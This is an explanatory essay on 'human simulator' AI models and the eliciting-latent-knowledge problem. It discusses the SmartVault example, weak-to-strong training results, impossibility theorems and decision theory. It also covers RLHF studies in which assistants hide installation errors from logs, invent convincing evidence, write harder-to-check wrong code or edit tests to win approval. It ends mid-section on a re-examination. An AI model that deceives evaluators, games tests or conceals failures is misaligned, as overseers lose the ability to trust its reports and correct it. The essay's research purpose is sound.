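# The harms of a superhuman AI that tells people what they would believe anyway

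## What is a human simulator, and why might training produce one?

Developers train many AI models by having people mark which outputs are right or good, then adjusting the model to produce more outputs of that kind. A model trained this way may learn to be right, or it may learn to predict what its judges will think. A model that learns the second is a human simulator. It answers questions with what a human evaluator would conclude from the evidence that human can see. Christiano, Cotra and Xu introduced the term in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. The report contrasts the human simulator with the direct translator, a model that answers the same questions by putting its own understanding of the situation into human terms.

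On most everyday questions, nobody could tell a human simulator from a model that answers truthfully, since people are usually right about what they can see for themselves. The difference matters when the model has information that people lack or cannot interpret. A human simulator then gives the answer a person would have reached without that information. Some would call this merely disappointing, because a human adviser would have given the same answer. Others think such a model does harm of its own. Which view is right depends partly on how a model becomes a simulator.

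### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues use an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond, to explain the problem. The building is full of sensors and actuators (parts that move or do things). An AI operates the actuators because the useful combinations are too complicated for the owner to work out. The owner watches the room through a camera.

The system's central component is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the SmartVault carries out those actions. People judge whether the forecast footage looks good, another model learns to predict their judgments, and a search procedure looks for action sequences that should win approval. The owner never has to understand the actions. But the footage can look good even when the diamond is missing, and this kind of search may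 even favour plans that interfere with the camera.

Suppose a thief takes the diamond and rigs the camera so that it still shows a diamond on the pedestal. If the predictor forecasts this footage correctly because of the rigging, its internal calculations must account for the rigging. Otherwise it would have forecast an empty pedestal. Information like this, which a model uses in its predictions but which does not appear in its answers, is called latent knowledge. To extract this information, the developers add a reporter, an extra output that shares the predictor's calculations and answers questions in plain language. They ask it whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

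Christiano and colleagues model both the predictor and the human as Bayes nets to show how the reporter could go right or wrong. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by probabilistic links, so knowing the values of some makes it possible to infer the rest. The predictor's net might have a variable for what occupies each point in space. The human's net is coarser, with a single variable for the diamond's location, whose values include "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack".

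In the 2021 report, a direct translator fills in what the human *should* believe. It starts from everything the predictor has inferred, goes through the points in space, finds the diamond in the robber's pack, sets the human variable to match, and answers "no". The report's human simulator fills in what the human *would* believe. It takes from the predictor only the earlier footage, the actions and the forecast footage, which is all that a human evaluator would have, and reasons as the human would. The footage shows a diamond and the actions are too complicated for the human to spot a problem, so it answers "yes".

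Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real neural networks are much messier than Bayes nets. They use the simple case as a test that a good training method should pass, and they doubt that messiness would make honesty easier to obtain.

### Why correct labels do not separate the two

Developers cannot label the cases they most care about, because nobody can tell what happened in them, but they can label easier ones. The 2021 report suggests letting a weak AI run the actuators, so that any tampering is crude enough for people to notice, and hoping that a reporter trained on those cases will keep answering honestly in harder ones. The table compares how the two reporters handle the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

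| Case | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe and in plain view | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Theft in plain view | No | No | No |
| Crude tampering that labellers notice | No | No | No |
| Skilled tampering that labellers miss, in the training data | Yes (mistaken) | No, which counts as an error | Yes, which counts as correct |
| Skilled tampering after training has ended | None | No | Yes |

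As long as people label every training case correctly, the two reporters give identical answers and so have identical loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Which reporter results then depends on which kind of solution training tends to settle on first, and Christiano and colleagues do not think the answer is obvious. The predictor already represents what is going on, so translating that representation might be the most natural thing to learn. But simulating the labeller is, in a sense, the literally correct way to reproduce the labels, because a labeller produced them.

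A labelling mistake breaks the tie in favour of the human simulator. If tampering fooled the labellers in 50 of 10,000 cases, a perfect direct translator would disagree with the labels 50 times, while a perfect human simulator would match them all. Even one such case gives the simulator a slightly better score, and that small advantage matters more the better the training process is at minimising loss.

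This argument holds only if the simulator can reproduce the labellers' mistake. No model can predict which labels a random slip will spoil, so random slips favour neither reporter. But if labellers always mistake a certain kind of doctored footage for real footage, a model can learn that rule. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for feedback in general. Neural networks tend to fit simple patterns first, so a model that already represents the truth well may not fit scattered errors. A systematic error is easier to fit because one simple rule, such as agreeing with the user, can account for many labels. The paper's experiments were small and tested a remedy rather than measuring how often errors persist, so this explanation of why some do is a reasoned conjecture.

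### What happens when models learn from a weaker supervisor

The SmartVault is imaginary, but much of the training of today's assistants works in a similar way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several responses to the same request. A reward model learns to predict which response they prefer, and further training adjusts the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This is a sensible way to teach good work if the evaluators can tell good work from bad, but otherwise the assistant learns to satisfy people who are mistaken.

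It is hard to study this directly for a superhuman model, one that knows or can work out more than its evaluators on the matter in question, because somebody has to know the right answers in order to score it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found a way round by letting a small model stand in for the humans. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model on those labels alone. For comparison, they trained the same large model on correct labels, which gave an estimate of the best it could do. The measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the large model recovers:

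performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Here "student" is the large model's accuracy when trained on weak labels, and "ceiling" is its accuracy when trained on correct ones. A model that only reproduces its supervisor's labels scores 0, and one that does as well as if those labels had all been correct scores 1.

The students, all from the GPT-4 family, nearly always did better than their supervisors. On a set of 22 language-understanding tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability typically recovered about half the gap. On the task closest to RLHF, predicting the preferences used to train ChatGPT, the students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

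Burns and colleagues then found signs of the human-simulator failure. Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if the students were copying mistakes. If a supervisor is right on 70% of cases and a student agrees with it on 80%, then both are wrong together on at least 10%. Students also overfitted to the weak labels when they were much larger than their supervisors. Their accuracy on the true answers rose at first and then fell, often well before they had seen all the training data once. Halting training at the best moment would have raised the share of the gap recovered by about 5 percentage points on the preference task and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires the correct answers, which the overseer of a superhuman model would not have.

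But larger students, surprisingly, copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they were trained to copy the supervisor and had more capacity to do so. Taken at face value, this suggests that the problem shrinks as models grow.

Burns and colleagues warned against taking this result at face value. Training had given their large models no incentive to learn how small models go wrong, whereas future models, trained on enormous amounts of human writing, will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. Human mistakes may therefore be easier to copy than a small model's mistakes were. In a side experiment, they found that a student able to reproduce its supervisor's reasoning exactly barely improved on the supervisor. When they replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student did far better than its labels.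 When they instead added random errors to the labels of a supervisor the student could imitate, the student removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones, ending up about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the errors were added.

### What later studies found

Work from 2025 and 2026 takes several approaches to the question and mostly supports the warning, but it does not settle how a strongly superhuman model would behave.

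*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a larger student beats a smaller teacher only when the data are limited. With enough of the teacher's outputs, the student's error rises again until it matches the teacher's, as expected of a student that can represent everything the teacher does. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists several current explanations of weak-to-strong success, including that training stops before the student has fully absorbed the teacher's errors. If this explanation is partly right, some of the encouraging results reflect unfinished imitation, and collecting more labels of the same quality could make a model more of a simulator.

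The kind of error matters too. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) summarizes the general finding that a student inherits the parts of its supervisor's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, worked out one important case mathematically and checked it in experiments. Their example is a classifier that tells cows from camels partly by the background, since cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts. If the minority of atypical pictures, such as a cow on sand, is equally common in the supervisor's training data and in the data it labels for the student, the student always overtakes the supervisor given enough labels. If the proportions differ, the student's advantage tends to shrink as the square of the difference grows, and it can disappear even with unlimited labels.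 It is easy to imagine such a mismatch for human evaluators, whose experience comes from ordinary cases and who must then judge unusual ones.

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) moved from classification to writing: solutions to mathematics problems, database code, and responses to instructions. Small models supplied the flawed examples and comparisons, and in a further test human workers under time pressure supplied them. Large models trained on the small models' examples outperformed the small models but still learned to imitate their mistakes. The next stage of training, a common form of RLHF called direct preference optimisation, added little or nothing when the comparisons were unreliable, but helped when they were perfectly reliable. So preference training needs judges who can recognise the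 copied errors in order to correct them.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) provides some fairly direct evidence that human opinions are as easy for a language model to pick up as Burns and colleagues feared. The paper studies methods for drawing correct answers out of a model without human labels on the task at hand. In one experiment, the model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem. When the researchers added a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Odd punctuation lowered the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and a change of grammatical tense by less than 2. A respected person's belief is apparently a much stronger signal inside the model than these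 surface features, and strong enough to lead most methods away from some correct answers. But the paper did not test weak-to-strong training, and the model in this experiment was fairly small.

A test in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) gives ambiguous evidence that a model shown human labels will simulate human judgment. The task was to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. Models could reach 80% accuracy and people about 60%, but prompting a model with human labels failed to bring out its full ability. The model may have been simulating human judgment, or it may have had nothing useful to learn from, since the 48 human labels in the prompts were right only 53.8% of the time, close to chance.

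A model doesn't inevitably copy its supervisor's mistakes, at least on a small scale. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* described a weak-to-strong experiment on two small open models. Two human researchers recovered 23% of the performance gap in a week. AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude then recovered 97%, which leaves very little room for inherited mistakes. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the gain then disappeared in production. The agents could also check their progress on an evaluation server, which required someone to have the right answers.

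My reading of all this would be too strong if it predicted that large models will copy people.

The evidence supports only the narrower claim that students tend to keep the mistakes they can predict, and that the 2023 size trend came from mistakes that were probably hard to predict.

### The 2026 impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that even making sure that every label is correct would not guarantee an honest model.

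Friedl and colleagues set up the problem with an AI weather reporter. It receives reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. The developers can check its answers about the reported temperature, but not about sunshine, which the reports don't measure. The AI may still have a good idea whether the sun was shining, since sunshine affects the things that the reports do measure. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the one that is most probable under the AI's own model of the world. But the developers' feedback can depend only on what they can observe, which doesn't include the sunshine itself.

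The theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes on the training cases but would make some elsewhere, and that the training method does not favor any one of the models that perform perfectly on the training cases. Under these assumptions, the method may produce a model that reports the evaluator's verdict rather than one that answers honestly.

The proof compares a goal that rewards the answer most likely to be true with one that rewards matching the evaluator's answer. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, both goals lead to exactly the same behaviour there, so nobody can tell from that behaviour which goal a model has acquired. The behaviour first differs when the evaluator gets a case wrong. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's correct labels and later meets code with faults too subtle for the engineer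 to find.

A companion theorem covers evaluators who do make mistakes in training. If the mistakes are learnable, every model that performs optimally in training is a simulator. Mistakes are learnable if, for some training question, the model's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. Suppose evaluators call bright but overcast days sunny four times out of five. On such days "sunny" earns the most reward, so an optimal model gives that answer even though its own calculations indicate that the day is overcast. If the evaluators instead err at random one time in ten, the honest answer still earns the most reward and the theorem does not apply.

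The first theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty by showing that training could return a simulator, but it does not give the probability of that outcome. The proof rests on a more general result about any two goals that coincide in training and diverge elsewhere, so the simulator is one possibility among others. Actual training methods also have biases that make some equally successful models more likely than others, such as the bias towards simple solutions that Harris and colleagues describe. These biases could make honesty more or less likely. The theorem also does not cover methods that examine more than a model's behaviour.

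The companion theorem does make a prediction, but about an idealised model that earns the maximum possible reward and whose answers affect nothing except that reward. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables, which may not hold for very advanced systems. A real model earns less than the maximum, and it could remain honest on questions where the evaluators' mistakes are too rare or too complicated for it to have learned the pattern in training.

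## Is it any worse than asking a human expert?

Suppose training has produced a human simulator, and all its users know what it is. Hospitals and building sites already rely on the opinions of human experts, who also miss what they cannot see. A model that gives the same opinions will make the same mistakes, and it seems odd to call it dangerous for doing no better. On this view, the only harm is forgone knowledge, the benefit people lose when a model leaves useful knowledge it has out of its answers.

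Within its limits this argument is sound, and the standard theory of decisions explains why.

### Why a repeated opinion does no harm

Decision theorists value information by the difference it makes to what somebody does. The idea is an old one: *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites a version from 1959, which counts the money a person can expect to gain by learning something before choosing. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a set of lecture notes, has the general formula:

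V(s) = E[ max over a of E[u(a, θ) | s] ] − max over a of E[u(a, θ)]

Here, a is an action, θ is the true state of the world, u is the payoff from taking that action in that state, s is the report, and E is a probability-weighted average. The first term is the payoff a person can expect from reading the report and then choosing the best action. The second is the best payoff they can expect without the report. The difference is never negative, because a person who learns nothing useful from the report can still choose the action they would have chosen without it. Stanford's teaching slide *Value-of-Information* states that free information "cannot make you worse off". Information has no value to someone whose decision it will not change.

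*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with the decision to carry an umbrella. Going without one on a wet day loses 100 points, carrying one on a dry day loses 50, and the other two outcomes lose none. Suppose a walker faces 100 mornings that all look the same, and it rains on 20 of them. A human forecaster predicts rain on 25 of the mornings, and it rains on 15 of those.

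| Who advises the walker | What the walker does | Points lost over 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Leaves the umbrella at home every day | 2,000 |
| A simulator of the walker | The same | 2,000 |
| The human forecaster | Carries it on the 25 days with a forecast of rain | 1,000 |
| A simulator of the forecaster | The same as with the forecaster | 1,000 |
| An honest model that foresees the weather perfectly | Carries it on the 20 wet days | 0 |

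Without an adviser, a walker does best to leave the umbrella at home, because carrying it every day would lose 50 points on each of 80 dry days. A simulator of the walker puts the chance of rain at 20%, which the walker had already worked out, so its report doesn't change the walker's decision and is worth zero points.

That zero does not depend on the numbers. If a model calculates its report entirely from evidence the decision-maker already has, the decision-maker could work out the report unaided and act on it in the same way. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, write the value that an AI's signal A adds for a person who already has information H as

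v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

When A only repeats what is in H, having both is worth no more than having H, and the added value is zero.

Blackwell's theorem, which the lecture notes prove, extends the point to every decision. In this theorem, signal Y is a garbling of signal X if someone could produce Y from X by adding noise or throwing away detail, without observing the world again. The theorem shows that X is at least as useful as Y for every decision, whatever the person believed beforehand, exactly when Y is a garbling of X. A simulator's answer is a garbling of the evidence its human evaluator sees, so the answer is never a better guide to a decision than the evidence itself. The theorem also applies to an honest model that has all of the human's evidence and more. If that model reported everything it had and people used the report well, it would be at least as good an adviser as the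 human on every question.

Even an independent second opinion sometimes has no value for making a decision. In one exercise in the *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* notes, two possibilities are equally likely and each observation is right three times in four. If a second, independent observation agrees with the first, it raises confidence from 75% to 90% but doesn't change the choice. If it disagrees, the two options become equally good, so switching gains nothing. An adviser who never improves a decision therefore isn't necessarily a bad one, let alone a harmful one.

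### Cheap expertise for people who have none

A simulator's report is worthless only to someone who already has the evidence and can interpret it. Everyone else may gain a lot from it. In the umbrella example, a simulated forecaster saves the walker as many points as the real one.

Amin and colleagues give a medical example. An AI that mainly summarises an X-ray adds almost nothing for an expert who has just read the same X-ray, but it can still help people who cannot read one. In their main model, an AI's signal adds less value as the user's own information becomes more precise, provided the user combines the two correctly. A nurse in a clinic without a radiologist could therefore benefit greatly from a simulated one, even if the real radiologist would find it useless.

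The simulator may even be slightly better than the experts it copies. A good simulator should reproduce the mistakes experts make regularly but leave out random slips caused by haste or tiredness. It also costs little to consult and is available at any hour. The formula assumes that people effortlessly draw every possible conclusion from their evidence, which nobody does, so an expert with 200 files to read might reasonably want a simulation of what they would think after reading them all.

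### Compared with what?

Whether a simulator does harm depends on what people would have had instead. Someone who would have had no adviser loses nothing by consulting a simulator and may gain, while someone who would have asked a human gets the same answer more cheaply. People lose only in comparison with having an honest superhuman model. The walker with a simulated forecaster loses 1,000 points this way, and the walker with a simulated self loses 2,000. This loss is the forgone knowledge, and it equals v(K, H) − v(S, H), where K is the honest model's report and S is the simulator's.

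Forgone knowledge can be enormous even when the other two comparisons show nothing wrong. Suppose a model can tell that a bridge will collapse when no engineer can. If it simulates engineers, it approves the bridge. The people who die are no worse off than if the town had relied on engineers alone, but most of us would blame a human engineer who had known about the fault and kept quiet. The dispute over whether a simulator is harmful is partly about which baseline people are entitled to.

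There is also some evidence that people gain most from a model that tells them what they don't already know. In a crowdsourced experiment, Guo and colleagues found that people's decisions improved more when they worked with a model whose predictions contained more information missing from human judgments. Amin and colleagues conclude from their theory that developers should train AI systems to predict what humans miss. A human simulator does nearly the opposite, since it tells people what they would believe anyway.

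The weak-to-strong experiments of Burns and colleagues include two of these baselines. The supervisor stands for the human adviser and the ceiling for the honest superhuman model, so the part of the gap between them that a student fails to recover represents knowledge the user never gets. The paper describes the danger for future models in the same terms, saying that a superhuman model that imitates its supervisor would output "human-level capabilities rather than its latent superhuman capabilities". Described this way, the failure sounds as if it only wastes the model's extra capabilities.

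Collin Burns drew a sharper distinction in 2022, while discussing training language models to write things that human evaluators believe. He imagined a model so good at predicting news articles that it could predict future ones, and which therefore understood the world better than people do in at least one important sense. Human evaluators could not assess its more complicated claims. If the model made only claims they could assess, it would be less useful than it could have been, which is a problem of competitiveness. If it made false claims because evaluators could not assess them correctly, it would be misaligned, meaning that it was doing something other than what its developers wanted.

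A human simulator makes some claims that people cannot assess, which counts against the view that it is harmless and merely less useful. After skilled tampering in the SmartVault, for example, it gives the owner a false answer that the owner cannot check. That fits Burns's description of misalignment. A defender can fairly reply that a human guard watching the same footage would have said the same false thing, but the defence then depends entirely on how closely consulting a simulator resembles consulting a person.

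### What the comparison with a human takes for granted

The two are equivalent only under certain conditions. There are five, and ordinary advice meets them so often that they are easy to overlook.

The comparison to a human expert is reassuring only if the plans being judged are ones a human could have proposed. A building inspector who checks an electrician's wiring knows the shortcuts electricians take, and thousands of earlier inspections give some idea of how far to trust the verdict. If a machine designs the wiring in a way no electrician would have thought of, there is no such record for judging the inspector's approval. A simulated inspector will approve both designs just as readily. Christiano and colleagues point out that developers could avoid this danger by not building systems that choose plans people cannot follow, but they worry that such systems will be very effective and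 that somebody will deploy them despite the risk.

A model that predicts an expert's judgment can also be worse than the expert if people search for inputs it approves. A loan officer would soon lose patience with an applicant who brought in 10,000 versions of the same form. A simulator of the officer will assess them all, and the applicant can then send the bank the version that best hides their debts. The officer's judgment is no worse than before, but this search favours applications that the officer misjudges.

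Readers must know that they are getting human opinion. If a patient mistakes a doctor's guess for a laboratory result, they may cancel the blood test that would have corrected it. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) has a comic version, in which a questioner asks an AI for an important superintelligent insight. The AI works out what the questioner already believes and blames all problems on the questioner's "outgroup", the people on the other side. The questioner is delighted, though someone who knew where the answer came from would have learned nothing from it. Amin and colleagues prove a result that shows why this matters. For a common family of ways to score errors, including squared error,

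improvement from the AI = v(A | H) − cost of misusing its report

The cost of misuse measures how much worse the reader's decisions are than the best ones they could have made with the same information. If the simulator only repeats what the reader already knows, v(A | H) is zero and only the cost of misuse remains. The simulator then cannot improve the reader's decisions and may make them worse.

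Another condition is that other checks stay in place and go wrong on different cases. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and each wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them checks a patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5%. If both flag it and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1%. But if the AI only reproduces the doctor's verdict, its flag adds no evidence and the chance is still 6.5%. A hospital that treats everyone with two flags would then treat about 14 healthy people for each sick one, while believing that most of its patients needed the treatment. It would have done better to keep a second doctor who makes different mistakes.

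Finally, the equivalence overlooks that good human advisers often do more than look at the evidence and give an opinion. A mechanic who is sent a photograph of a car and asked whether it is safe to drive will probably ask for the car to be brought in. With the car on a ramp, the mechanic may find a corroded brake pipe that no photograph would have shown, or may refuse to pass the car without a road test. A simulator trained on mechanics' yes-or-no verdicts about photographs gives the verdict a mechanic would have reached from the photograph alone. If developers let the mechanics answer "I can't tell", the simulator might learn to give that answer too, but somebody would still have to inspect the car. In the SmartVault, a suspicious human guard could walk in and pick up the diamond, while the simulated guard has only the footage and the list of actions.

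## What happens when plans are chosen because the simulator approves of them?

A human simulator that only answers questions makes the same mistakes people would, about as often. The problem arises when developers use its approval to decide what to build or do, because a search that keeps whatever the simulator approves will keep not only the good plans but also every bad plan that a person would mistake for a good one. This effect is called selection pressure, and it also occurs when a system is trained to get the simulator's approval.

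In the SmartVault, the owner wanted a reporter to help reject plans that tamper with the camera. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" points out that if training produces a human simulator, the incentive to tamper returns. The simulator approves a plan that replaces the diamond with a good fake, just as the owner would have, so the search does not reject it.

### Why the pool of plans matters

An invented example shows how much can change while the judge stays the same. A reviewer at a water company assesses plans for repairing a dam, approving every good plan and every plan that only looks good, and rejecting the rest. Colleagues submit 1,000 plans for routine repairs. Later the company uses a machine to generate a million plans for a harder job, repairing the dam without draining the reservoir, and a perfect simulator of the reviewer assesses them.

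| | Colleagues' plans | Machine-generated plans |
|---|---|---|
| Plans submitted | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Good | 200 | 100 |
| Only look good | 10 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 210 | 1,100 |
| Share of approved plans that are bad | 5% | 91% |
| Share of bad plans that win approval | 1.25% | 0.1% |

The bottom row shows the false approval rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accept as right. This rate is lower for the machine's plans, so a company that monitored only this figure would conclude that its reviewing had improved. But good plans are now so rare that convincing bad plans outnumber them ten to one, much as false alarms outnumbered real cases of the rare disease.

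The real reviewer would have approved the same 1,100 plans but would never have finished reviewing all one million, just as the loan officer would never have finished reviewing 10,000 forms.

The 91% figure depends entirely on numbers chosen for illustration. Nobody knows the real ratio of good plans to convincing bad ones for any important task, and if good plans were more common, most approved plans would be fine. But the ratio is likely to get worse as machines take over the planning, because people will want help with harder tasks, for which good plans are rarer, and because a machine can come up with strange plans that no colleague would have submitted.

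### How far to search

Most systems give each candidate a score and take the highest, so it matters whether the convincing bad plans score above the good ones. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out exactly how. Their subject is sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with what a user believes even when the user is wrong, but the result holds for any flaw. A model writes N answers, and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Then

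change in the rate of the flaw = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

g is 1 if an answer has the flaw and 0 if it doesn't. U is the fraction of the model's ordinary answers that score no higher than this one. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Raising U to a large power gives a number close to zero except for the very highest-scoring answers. An answer that scores higher than 90% of the others has a weight of 0.39 when N is 10, and 0.00003 when N is 100. So a hard search makes a flaw more common if it is over-represented among those top answers, and less common if it is under-represented there.

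Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for RLHF, with the strength of the training in place of N. When training is weak, the effect depends on whether flawed answers score higher on average, but when it is strong, a few flawed answers with extremely high scores can outweigh a good average.

In a second invented example, each plan a machine produces has a 90% chance of being plainly bad, a 9.9% chance of being good, and a 0.1% chance of being a fake that scores higher than any good plan, just as a doctored photograph can easily look cleaner than a real one. The company takes the top-scoring plan.

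| Plans drawn | Chance the chosen plan is good | Chance it is a fake | Chance it is plainly bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 10 | 64% | 1% | 35% |
| 50 | 95% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 500 | 61% | 39% | almost 0 |
| 5,000 | 1% | 99% | almost 0 |

Searching through more plans helps a great deal at first, but past about 50 plans it does harm. The company can't detect this harm from the scores, because they keep rising. If the good plans outscored the fakes, the company would choose a fake only about three times in 10,000 after drawing 50 plans, and searching further would lower that risk further.

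The danger therefore depends on whether something false can look better to the judge than something true. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often scored agreement with a false belief higher than a correction. No people judged the answers in that experiment.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

A bad result can outscore a good one when the judge misses the part that went wrong. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case mathematically. It considers RLHF in which the AI has full information about its surroundings and the human evaluator has only some of it, as when an assistant works in the background and the user reads a summary.

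Write s for everything that happens while the AI carries out a task, and G(s) for the true value of that to the human, which Lang and colleagues call the return. The human sees only an observation o(s), such as a log file. From this the human forms a belief, B(s′ | o), which gives a probability to each course of events s′ that might lie behind the observation. The return as it looks to the human is the average over those possibilities:

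G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) × G(s′)

A human comparing two results tends to choose the one with the higher G_obs, and does so more reliably when the difference is larger. Ordinary RLHF treats these choices as though the human had seen everything, so its reward model learns G_obs rather than G, and if it learns G_obs perfectly, it is a human simulator.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Let J be the average true return of a policy and J_obs its average return as it looks to the human. Training selects for J_obs. To describe how the two come apart, Lang and colleagues define two errors. The overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero. It follows that

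J_obs = J + average overestimation − average underestimation

An AI can therefore raise its score by doing better work, which is what developers want, or by making people overestimate it more or underestimate it less.

Lang and colleagues call the second deceptive inflation. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to another if it looks better to the human and the human overestimates it by more. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

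It is often harmless for a policy to make people underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call it overjustification when the policy does so at the expense of its true performance. They compare this to a PhD student who has one hour a week with a supervisor. The student could report on last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the time on what to do next. Spending the whole hour on last week's work would leave the supervisor better informed, but with no time to discuss what the student should do next.

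The main theorem, Theorem 4.5, compares a policy that looks best to the human but isn't with one that is truly best but doesn't look it. Relative to the truly best policy, the best-looking one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. The best-looking policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so by the equation above, its overestimation minus its underestimation must be larger. Either people overestimate it more, which is deceptive inflation because it also looks better, or they underestimate it less, which is overjustification because it also performs worse.

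In their example, an assistant installs graphics drivers on a computer and may then install CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for running programs on its graphics chips. A human reads the log. The assistant can install CUDA normally, install it with an added instruction that discards error messages, or skip it. If the installation fails and the errors were discarded, the log has no mention of CUDA, just as if the assistant had never tried to install it.

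The following values are invented. Installing CUDA succeeds half the time, and success is worth 6 points. A failure that the user can see loses 5 points, and a hidden failure loses 8, because the user carries on without knowing. Skipping the installation is worth 0. When the user sees a silent log, they think there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure and a 75% chance that the assistant skipped the job, so they value silence at −2.

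| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value as it looks to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Installs CUDA with normal logging | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs CUDA and discards the errors | −1 | 2 |
| Skips CUDA | 0 | −2 |

An assistant trained on this human's choices learns to discard the errors, which is the worst of the three options. With these numbers, training favors hiding errors until the human believes a silent log has more than a 62.5% chance of concealing a failure.

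A suspicious human creates the opposite problem. In a companion example, the assistant installs a software package called NumPy, and a successful installation leaves no message in the log. If the human doubts that a missing message means success, the assistant learns to print a long, detailed log that the human would rather not read. Lang and colleagues trained agents on both examples with a simulated human. The agents stopped hiding errors at exactly the point the theory predicted, and in the NumPy example the theory failed in only four of the cases tested.

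The theorem applies to a policy that is perfectly optimised for what it has learned from unlimited comparisons. It assumes that the same events always produce the same observation, and that the human weighs up every possible course of events. Nobody does that, but Lang and colleagues expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad. The theorem doesn't show how large the errors will be, or how often the policy that looks best will differ from the one that is best. The two would never differ if the human knew exactly how the AI behaves and reasoned perfectly, and developers could correct for some of the gap if they knew what evaluators believe.

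### An experiment on real readers and programmers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training makes a model better at fooling real people. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program to solve a problem.

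For the reading task, the researchers trained one model to satisfy a reward model that imitated human ratings of such arguments, and another to satisfy a reward model built from the general preferences of chatbot users. They had too few human ratings of programs to build a similar reward model for the programming task. In a pilot study, their evaluators had usually checked a program by running two or three simple tests of their own, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This crude reward was a fairly good human simulator. Its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one evaluator and another and 0.49 between the evaluators' verdicts and the truth.

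People then judged the results on 250 questions for each task. Thirty-five readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per question. Ten students with experience programming in Python had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and none of the judges knew whether an output came from before or after training.

| Training | False approval rate before | False approval rate after | Rise in overall approval |
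|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

False approvals rose by about 24 points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs, while the models became barely any more accurate. The evaluators had not become careless, since the students spent slightly longer on each program after the models were trained than before, and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues trained models on the true answers instead, correctness improved and the wrong outputs misled people far less often, so the problem came from the reward rather than from training itself.

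The outputs had changed in ways that made the judges more likely to approve them. On the reading task, both the original and the trained models invented evidence, but the trained models' inventions were more believable. One backed a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. Incorrect programs became more tangled and harder to read, so the students relied more on running tests, and some wrong programs passed every test the students wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3%. The original program was easier to catch because its mistake was plainly visible. Coding agents that can edit the tests can get approval even more directly by changing them.

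### The 2026 re-examination

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, gives good reason to doubt that ordinary training explains these results. While rerunning the experiment to build on it, the researchers noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

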